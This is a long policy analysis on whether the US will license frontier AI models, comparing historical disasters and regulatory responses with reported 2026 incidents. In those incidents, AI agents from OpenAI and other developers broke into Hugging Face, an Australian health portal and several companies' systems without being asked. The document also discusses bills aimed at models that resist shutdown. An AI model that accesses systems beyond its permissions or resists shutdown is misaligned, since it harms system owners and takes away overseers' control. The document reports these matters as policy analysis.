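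The old rule had therefore mostly worked, thanks to Kelsey's stubbornness, but Congress replaced it anyway. Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting a drug bill that grew out of his investigation of high prices. After the thalidomide story broke, he reintroduced it with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962, less than three months after the *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page. Under section 104 of the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962), a drug stays off the market if the government misses its 180-day deadline for approving the application or offering a hearing.

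The 1962 law is best known for requiring proof that a drug is effective. Kefauver had already wanted that requirement, and it had little to do with thalidomide, which worked quite well as a sedative. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason Foundation's review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes agency officials who looked for chances to extend their influence. In both 1937 and 1962, a regulator with experienced staff was ready to use the law that the accident helped to pass.

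### Pathogens, pipelines and Bhopal

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with white supremacist ties, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. Nobody fell ill. Prosecutors found that owning plague was not a crime, and Harris was convicted of fraud over the order. Congress responded with a section in an anti-terrorism act of April 1996. Laboratories that sent or received certain dangerous agents had to register with the government, but those that only kept them did not.

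Officials and a House subcommittee had been discussing this gap since 1999. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. That October, the Patriot Act made it a crime to hold such agents without a peaceful purpose. An act of 12 June 2002, about eight months after the first death, required everyone who possessed a listed agent to register. In practice this registration is a licence, because a laboratory may not hold the agent until the government has checked its people and issued a certificate.

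The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, who killed himself before any trial. If the FBI was right, the new law would probably not have stopped him, because he had lawful access to anthrax and his laboratory could have obtained a certificate.

An agency can move much faster when it doesn't need a new law, as pipeline security shows. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but relied on voluntary guidelines until 2021. On 7 May 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Nobody died, but drivers across the South-East queued for petrol.

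On 27 May the TSA ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. The TSA could act within 20 days of the attack because Congress had already empowered it to issue urgent directives without public comment. A 2022 revision required the companies to get the TSA's approval for their security plans, but none of the directives required them to get permission to keep operating.

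In March 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that a witness at a House hearing in December 2026 was still warning of the gaps that would remain unless the law was implemented.

Even a much deadlier accident may not lead to licensing. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The company made the same gas in West Virginia, where a leak of another chemical sent more than 100 people to hospital the following August. Congress responded in October 1986 with a law that makes companies tell local officials which dangerous chemicals they hold and report what they release, but it did not require a federal licence to run a chemical plant. Campaigners had already won "right to know" laws in several states, including New Jersey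 in 1983, so they had disclosure ready to propose as a remedy.

| Event | Deaths | Time until the new rule | What the rule required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated antitoxin, 1901 | 13 children | About 8 months | Licence |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 | About 8 months | Notification with a 60-day wait |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Thousands of babies, nearly all abroad | Under 3 months from the front-page story | Licence to sell |
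| Mail-order plague, 1995 | None | About 11 months | Registration to send or receive |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | About 8 months | Licence to hold, under the name of registration |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None | 20 days | Incident reports and security measures |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands, in India | About 22 months | Disclosure |

Three of the seven events led to rules requiring approval in advance, but the number of deaths doesn't predict which three. Five deaths from anthrax led to a stricter rule than about 105 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, and thousands of deaths at Bhopal led to one of the mildest rules.

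Three in seven is also too high an estimate for the next accident, because these events are well known partly for the laws that followed them. Historians of regulation start with a law and look for its cause, so they seldom write about accidents that changed nothing. If 200 disasters of similar size took place in a century, and five of them each led Congress to create an approval system, then every approval system would have followed a disaster, but only 2.5 per cent of the disasters would have led to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has counted the real ones, but confusing the two proportions is a common error in arguments about AI.

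### The AI break-ins of 2026

The June order followed a new capability, that of Mythos, rather than an accident. The accidents came soon afterwards.

In the Australian Medicare case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to confidential data on a government health portal. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) says the break-in went unnoticed for days and also affected a customer of a second company, Modal. Anthropic then said its models had hacked into three companies' systems.

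Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, adds Google and Meta to the list of developers whose models had carried out hacks by December. He also writes that Anthropic's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Krishnan attributes the attack only to OpenAI's models.

The first official response to the July break-in was mild. About two weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the situation and that Trump said he was looking at controls. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, wanted at least a "rudimentary framework" of regulation, and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden also thought the response was inadequate.

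Three House Democrats then wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, asking for a full list of such incidents by 2 October. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report on the letter, *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, mentions unauthorised access to the websites of the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the letter, the Democrats also complained that OpenAI had not given timely notice of the Australian breach.

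On 30 September, the day after the White House accord, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI companies should pay for harm from faulty products, as other manufacturers do. Richard Blumenthal pointed out that companies could stop feeling "morally bound" by the accord. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do.

These break-ins did little visible harm compared with the earlier accidents, and nobody is known to have died. A parent in 1937 could picture a child swallowing raspberry-flavoured medicine, and drivers in 2021 could see the queue at the petrol station, but most people had probably never visited Hugging Face. The Australian case is easier to understand because people know why medical records are private. The break-ins most resemble the mail-order plague case of 1995, which also alarmed officials mainly because of the harm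 that could have happened.

The public can easily tell whose models carried out the hacks, but legal blame is less clear. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires an intention to enter a computer without permission, and in many of these cases nobody had asked the model to break in. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against the companies, but Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds no clear answer in existing law. Officials faced similar gaps when they had to seize the Elixir for its name and prosecute Harris for fraud, and those gaps became good arguments for new laws. The gap in the hacking law, though, is an argument for making developers liable, which would not require anyone to approve their models. Hawley has suggested changing that law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks.

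Witnesses at a House hearing on 2 December acted much like the groups Birkland describes, which try to widen or contain an issue. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, used the break-ins to argue for compulsory testing before release, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours lighter regulation, attributed the Hugging Face attack to "human decisions" that existing law could already address. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, also wanted to know where current law fell short. He doubted the value of a rule that takes two or three years to write, because the technology will have changed by then. Rules can sometimes be written faster. The TSA wrote its first pipeline directive in under three weeks, but only because it already had the power to issue one.

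By early December the break-ins had not led to a new federal statute. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported several bills and drafts in Congress but no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The June disclaimer remained in place, and the executive branch had added the voluntary accord and Clayton's task force.

This is weak evidence that the break-ins will never change the law. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in late July, little more than four months before the December hearing. Of the six acts of Congress in the table, only the drug law of 1962 passed that quickly, and three of the others took about eight months. Eight months after the disclosure will be late March 2027, when Democrats will control Congress. Trump could still veto a bill, and he has objected to anything that might hold the industry back.

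The kind of law an accident or attack would produce is easier to predict than its date. The leading proposals AP lists include safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, but not a licence. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included a licence in their 2023 outline, but three years later, with a real accident to discuss, Hawley talked about liability. No federal agency has the job of regulating frontier models, so an AI licence also lacks the kind of official sponsor that the FDA provided for drugs. A break-in with victims visible to voters might change this, but a senator who wanted to act within weeks would find more finished text on audits and reporting than on approval.

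### Harm before release

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any question of selling the models involved, so a release licence would not have prevented it. One of the models belonged to the GPT-5.6 family, whose launch the government had delayed and then cleared. That was the nearest thing to a release licence, applied to the same model or a closely related one, and it did not control what OpenAI did in its own tests. Another was an unreleased prototype, for which OpenAI would not yet have needed to apply for a licence.

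This is a strong argument against a release licence as a remedy for these particular incidents, but it is weaker evidence that Congress won't create one, because lawmakers don't always match the remedy to the harm. After thalidomide caused birth defects, they required proof that new drugs were effective. After the anthrax letters, they introduced a certificate that the FBI's suspect could probably have worked under.

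Lawmakers can also regulate tests and sales in the same act. American patients had taken thalidomide only in trials, and the 1962 law addressed trials as well as sales. It let the health secretary require animal tests before a drug was given to people, and it required companies to have their investigators promise to seek patients' consent in most cases. An AI law that followed this pattern would require a developer to show how it contained a model during testing, and then to apply again to sell it.

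The pathogen rules are a closer model for harm in testing. Plague is not sold to the public, so the danger depends on who holds it and how well they contain it. If politicians come to see frontier models this way, the objection to a release licence could lead them to require a stricter licence, to possess or test a model at all. The June disclaimer rejects a licence for "development", which probably includes testing, so this stricter licence would break the promise more plainly than a second request to delay a launch. Compulsory incident reports and containment rules would not break it, and they would have applied to OpenAI's test in July.

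## Voters, companies and rivalry with China

An accident gives politicians a reason to act, but their response depends partly on who would gain or lose from a licence. Most voters want stricter control of AI, although pollsters have rarely asked them about licensing itself. AI companies disagree about binding rules. Competition with China has given officials reasons both to leave developers alone and to control who uses their models.

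### What voters want

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 per cent of Americans called the speed of AI development "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought it too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Among all adults, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

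This unease predates the summer's break-ins. In February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable. Still, they show no sign that the break-ins made many more people think AI was moving too fast.

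Worry about AI is a poor guide to support for licensing, because a worried voter might equally want stricter liability, fewer data centres or more caution from the companies. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 favoured a careful approach. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 77 per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But slightly more gave "a great deal of responsibility" to the industry (54 per cent) than to the federal government (51 per cent).

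Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, just before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. One option was to make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe, which is close to a licence to train. This ban won 63 per cent support when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent when the alternative was compulsory safety measures, which 66 per cent preferred. A poll that offered only a licence or no regulation would probably exaggerate support for a licence in the same way.

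Four polls asked about something closer to approval before release. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between voluntary and required government review. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers a power to block dangerous systems. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates mandatory testing. A Quinnipiac University poll, described in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, asked about independent safety standards.

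| Source | Who answered | Proposal | Support | Nearest instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Companies must submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release | 65%, against 22% for voluntary review | Notification, unless the review is binding |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | The federal government may block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% | Power to halt |
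| The Hill | Republican voters, May 2026 | Models must undergo independent security testing | 71%, against 17% for voluntary testing | Outside audit |
| El Balad | Americans, autumn 2026 | Companies must meet independent safety standards | 86% | Outside audit that a model must pass |

None of these proposals specifies whether a company could release a model if the government didn't answer, and that is what separates a licence from weaker rules. Under Verasight's wording, the government can block a model only after somebody finds a risk, so a model would be released if the review was too slow. The AI Policy Institute also asked about a review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", and 68 per cent preferred that to stepping in mainly after problems occur. Of the poll questions, this comes closest to describing a licence, but it didn't mention that a drug company has to wait for approval.

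Some of the institute's other questions encourage agreement. One asked whether people agreed both that there was "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it, which left no good answer for anyone who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it. Even so, support for some kind of compulsory check is too large, and appears in too many polls, for wording to explain all of it.

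Politicians care more about opinions that change votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's November exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the same total of 56 per cent but describes the subject as "AI and data centers". The difference matters because people can oppose a data centre for reasons unrelated to frontier models. When survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views on local data centres, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers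 Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

Voters' views on AI and on data centres are partly linked. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports a different exit poll, in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But a senator can answer many of the complaints about data centres by making the centres pay for their own electricity. A licence based on hacking tests also wouldn't help the Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries. Voters have given Congress good reason to pass a law on AI, but much less reason to choose a licence over an audit.

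### Congress and the president's veto

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). They will also have a House majority of at least 259 to 173, with three seats unaccounted for, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will be able to open investigations without Trump's agreement, but a law normally needs his signature. Just before the election, he said that if Democrats won he would "become Mr. Veto", and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (both quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026).

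Congress can override a veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. In the Senate, a bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to prevent a final vote. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
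| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The Senate is the harder chamber for an override, because a quarter of its 44 Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Josh Hawley, who co-wrote the 2023 licensing outline, is one candidate, and others may come from the group of Republican politicians who asked Trump in May to require approval for potentially dangerous systems. But asking a president to adopt a policy is much easier than voting to override his veto of it.

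Congress overrode a Trump veto on 1 January 2021, when the Senate voted 81 to 13 to pass the annual defence bill (Fairbanks Daily News-Miner, *In rare rebuke to Trump, Senate votes to override veto*). Lawmakers of both parties considered the bill essential, and Trump had less than three weeks left in office. A standalone AI licensing bill would have neither advantage. Its supporters would do better to attach it to a defence or spending bill, as Congress did with the drone register in 2017, though Trump could still bargain for the licensing measure's removal before the final vote.

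Democrats would first have to agree on what to attach. AP found no agreement on whether federal rules should replace state ones, or on whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has left open the possibility of a special panel, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. The strictest of the leading proposals, and the closest to a licence, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

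The election also makes the promise harder to strengthen, because a statutory ban on licensing would now have to pass two Democratic chambers. Until at least January 2029, the promise will therefore probably remain a sentence in an executive order. Trump has little incentive to delete it. He thinks AI is vital to global competition and drives the stock market, and he can't run again, so voters who dislike his handling of AI can't vote him out.

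### Which companies want the promise kept

The failed signing in May showed which companies gained from having no compulsory review. Musk and Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the draft, both run companies that were trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A fixed waiting period would hurt a developer in that position more than the lack of a federal endorsement would.

Investors also gain if fast releases bring in revenue, and the White House pays attention to their losses. In November Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's directors to reinstate him, and the directors did. Regulation did not cause the fall, but the episode suggests how a president might react if a licensing bill caused a similar one.

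Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more regulation. In response to the June order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory third-party testing that would let governments block high-risk releases. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists the risks he had in mind as cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commerce Department then used a much cruder power to block Anthropic's models. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

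A company can want binding rules for selfish reasons as well as sincere ones. If it delays a model that failed a safety test, its customers can go to a rival that didn't run the test. A rule that binds both companies removes that risk. Large DNA suppliers wanted compulsory screening for the same reason. After the events of June, a published rule might also look safer to a developer than another unexpected letter.

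Critics suspect that established AI companies favour licensing because it protects them from competition. Sacks made this familiar argument in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of frightening the public. Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. If the tests, lawyers and security needed for an application cost $25 million, that is 0.1 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $25 billion, but 25 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Large companies can also afford to send staff to the meetings where officials write the standards, and may steer the standards towards tests that their own models already pass. In Verasight's poll, 43 per cent of Americans thought the rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit those companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

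Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers can exempt small companies. The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of the House published in June, would require safety plans only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Haug Partners. The largest developers would also face most of the delays, since they release most of the frontier models. A small company that rents a model from one of them would not need a licence, but it would have to wait for the new model.

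The reply is fairly convincing for the most expensive models, because the price of computing power already keeps small companies from building them. It is less convincing if the licensing threshold depends on what a model can do. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build models that pass a fixed threshold for hacking ability. An exemption based on revenue would then leave dangerous models unlicensed unless it was removed.

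Developers of open models have the strongest reason to fear a licence, whatever their size. A regulator would probably want the power to suspend a licence after an accident, but a company that has published its weights can't withdraw the model, so it might be unable to meet the licence's conditions. Reporting duties and liability would be easier for such a company to manage, although liability for what other people do with its model could still ruin it.

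### Federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws

Companies that dislike federal rules may still accept them to escape state ones. If twenty states each required a separate $2 million audit, a developer that sells nationwide would pay $40 million. Replacing these with a single $10 million federal audit would save it $30 million, even if the federal auditors were stricter than any state's. The developer would also no longer have to design its products around the most demanding state.

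The Great American AI Act offered this kind of exchange. The draft combined compulsory audits and incident reports with a ban on state laws aimed specifically at model development (EY, 2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) says the ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and calls this one of the most controversial parts of the debate.

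The November elections made relief from state laws more valuable to companies but harder to get. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments, which Lau and colleagues think may act faster than Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been rewriting the bipartisan FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Companies would then have to meet the federal duties and any stricter state rules. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

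Voters might accept an end to state regulation of AI in exchange for a federal law. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, half thought states should be free to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20 per cent wanted states to set their own rules, and 16 per cent would have barred them from regulating it. This matters for the June promise because the federal rules companies have offered to accept are audits and reports. If Congress accepted that offer, it could show voters a law, and the companies would have another reason to oppose licensing, since it would be a second burden.

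### China as a reason to wait and a reason to control

Trump's best-known argument against restraints is that they would help China. On this view, American developers have only a small lead, a compulsory review would slow them while Chinese rivals carried on, and whoever has the best models will gain a military and economic advantage that could be hard to reverse.

Rivalry with China is a much stronger argument against a licence to train models than against a licence to release them. Suppose that the American lead is six months, and that each new model has to wait 30 days for a licence to release. Customers abroad might buy a Chinese model during that month, but the NSA can use the finished American one, as it used Mythos without a public release. The developer can also train its next model while it waits, so the delays don't accumulate. If each training run has to wait 30 days for a licence,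 however, they may well do so. After six generations of models the delays would total 180 days, enough to use up the whole lead if nothing else changed.

Most Americans want the United States to stay ahead in AI but do not accept that this requires fewer rules. Gallup found that 79 per cent thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, but only 9 per cent wanted AI developed as fast as possible if that meant fewer rules on safety and data security. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in September, reports that people wanted to slow AI down and also to develop it faster than China. The United States could do both if its lead were long enough, but a president who had to choose would disappoint many of the same people either way.

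The same rivalry can push officials towards control. If a model can find flaws in American computer networks, people who fear China will worry that Chinese agents could steal its weights or use it through a false account. These worries lead to demands for identity checks, security standards and employee vetting, and perhaps for government permission before release. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between two goals, 71 per cent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17 per cent chose developers' freedom to innovate. Officials can therefore defend a good deal of control as a way to compete with China.

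In 2026 the Commerce Department acted on both the argument that selling American technology abroad is a source of strength and the argument that foreign access to it is a danger. The administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which can train advanced models, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues, though none had been delivered. A month later the department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

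The scandal at Nvidia concerned Huang's affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The New York Times had reported that she was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power on restricted chips through foreign data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, while Trump was helping Huang get his job back.

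Controls on chips need not lead to a licence for models. They could even reduce the pressure to move quickly, because a China with fewer advanced chips would take longer to catch up, and a 30-day review in the United States would do less harm. But they also expand the office that sent the June letter and give its staff more practice in deciding who may use American AI. If Chinese spies stole the weights of a frontier model, that office could impose new security conditions under export law without changing the June disclaimer. If a Chinese company instead published an equally capable model, Trump's case against delay would be much stronger.

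## Rules that could take the place of a licence

The argument that a licence will come anyway assumes that no weaker rule will satisfy the people who want control. That assumption was hard to test in June 2026, because the federal government had tried only Biden's reporting duty. By December three states had laws on frontier models, the European Union could order a model off its market, and members of Congress were promoting many competing proposals. As before, a rule counts as a substitute rather than a licence if a developer that has filed its papers can release the model without waiting for the government to respond.

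### Proposals to license or prohibit

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released the most complete plan for a licence, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more. A new federal authority would charter smaller companies, and every charter would need fresh approval after ten years. Companies would also have to show in isolated government test sites that their high-risk systems were safe, then get federal approval to release them.

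Her plan therefore licenses both the company and the model. The largest developers would need a vote of Congress to get a charter. Because 41 senators can usually prevent a final vote, they could deny a company its charter without ever discussing its models. Much of the plan has little to do with dangerous models. For example, it would put union representatives on company boards and stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The plan is still a framework rather than a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

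The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced development and bar the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The models that broke into Hugging Face have already done the second of these. The ban could reach products now on sale if meeting one criterion is enough, but it might reach nothing yet if a model must meet them all.

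Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill on models that can design more capable successors. It would ban these models until Congress had put safeguards in place. It would also punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems, which implies that someone would have to authorise them.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed a licence in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced system until they had complied with a Department of Energy testing programme. The programme would amount to a licence if officials could withhold or delay the last step; otherwise it would be a compulsory test. If the bill hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, it will lapse along with every other bill pending in the present Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

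### Powers to stop a release

More senior politicians have backed a power to stop dangerous models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

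The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, which could determine whether their bill creates a licence. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If a developer could release a model after a fixed period even when the experts hadn't finished, the rule would be a form of notification. But if the developer had to wait for them, overworked experts could hold back a model by not completing their tests. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and in January Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them set the Senate's agenda.

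Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply at a later stage. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers but not copies of published weights, so the requirement could work as a ban on open models unless Congress exempted them.

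Anthropic has more experience of a government halt than any other developer, because the June letter kept its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. On 16 October the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

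Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even then the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other agency could halt one independently. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The draft addresses each of Anthropic's grievances from June by setting a written standard, making one department responsible and involving a judge before the halt instead of after it. It would also be harder to use than the competing House bill, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "weaker" though "pretty reasonable".

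The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a very large general-purpose model to notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, but the developer does not have to wait for approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order covers only the European market, so an American developer could keep selling the same model at home.

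### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, combines nearly every instrument short of a licence. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and its duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion.

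One clause requires registration, though it is worded like a licensing rule. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official has to approve it. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a whole year, which is little for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

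Any developer of a frontier model would also have to publish a report on it, including the results of its risk assessments, by the time it released the model. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had. A developer that discovered a serious incident, such as the theft of weights or the loss of control over a model, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

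The very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The bill would license the verifier rather than the developer. The verifier judges whether a developer's promises are good enough, not just whether it keeps them. The bill defines good enough as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about any faults, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is adequate.

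An unfavourable opinion does not automatically affect sales. Under the bill, a developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for hiring no verifier, refusing it access or misreporting its answers, but not for having safety measures that the verifier finds inadequate. This supports the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks.

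Under the bill, only an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model. The order can cover development and internal use as well as sales, and can apply to particular groups of people, as the June letter did to foreigners. The secretary may issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. In the meantime, courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days and is renewable, and the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. A model could therefore stay off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding.

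The summer's holds on Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.6 were each short enough to be covered by one provisional order. The bill would therefore give a company in that position a hearing and a written reason, but the hold would probably end before a court heard the case.

How often a secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk", which an order requires. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster of roughly the size in Anthropic's draft. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off. A secretary could argue that any model with strong hacking skills meets the test on the day its developer finishes it, and the emergency power would then come close to a veto over each new model. Fathom (2026),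 a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, reads the bill more narrowly and wants Congress to add tools for closing gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The bill does not expressly disclaim a federal licence, but two of its provisions would give some of the same protection. The emergency process would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned the section. The Institute for Law & AI asked for this kind of protection after June, when it called the use of ill-fitting legal powers without due process a serious problem that Congress should fix.

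However, the protection only covers restrictions justified by catastrophic risk, so it might not apply if the Commerce Department sent another letter and defended it as ordinary export control, aimed at what foreign spies might learn. An informal request to delay a launch might count as an action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, but a company willing to sue over a request would probably have refused it in the first place.

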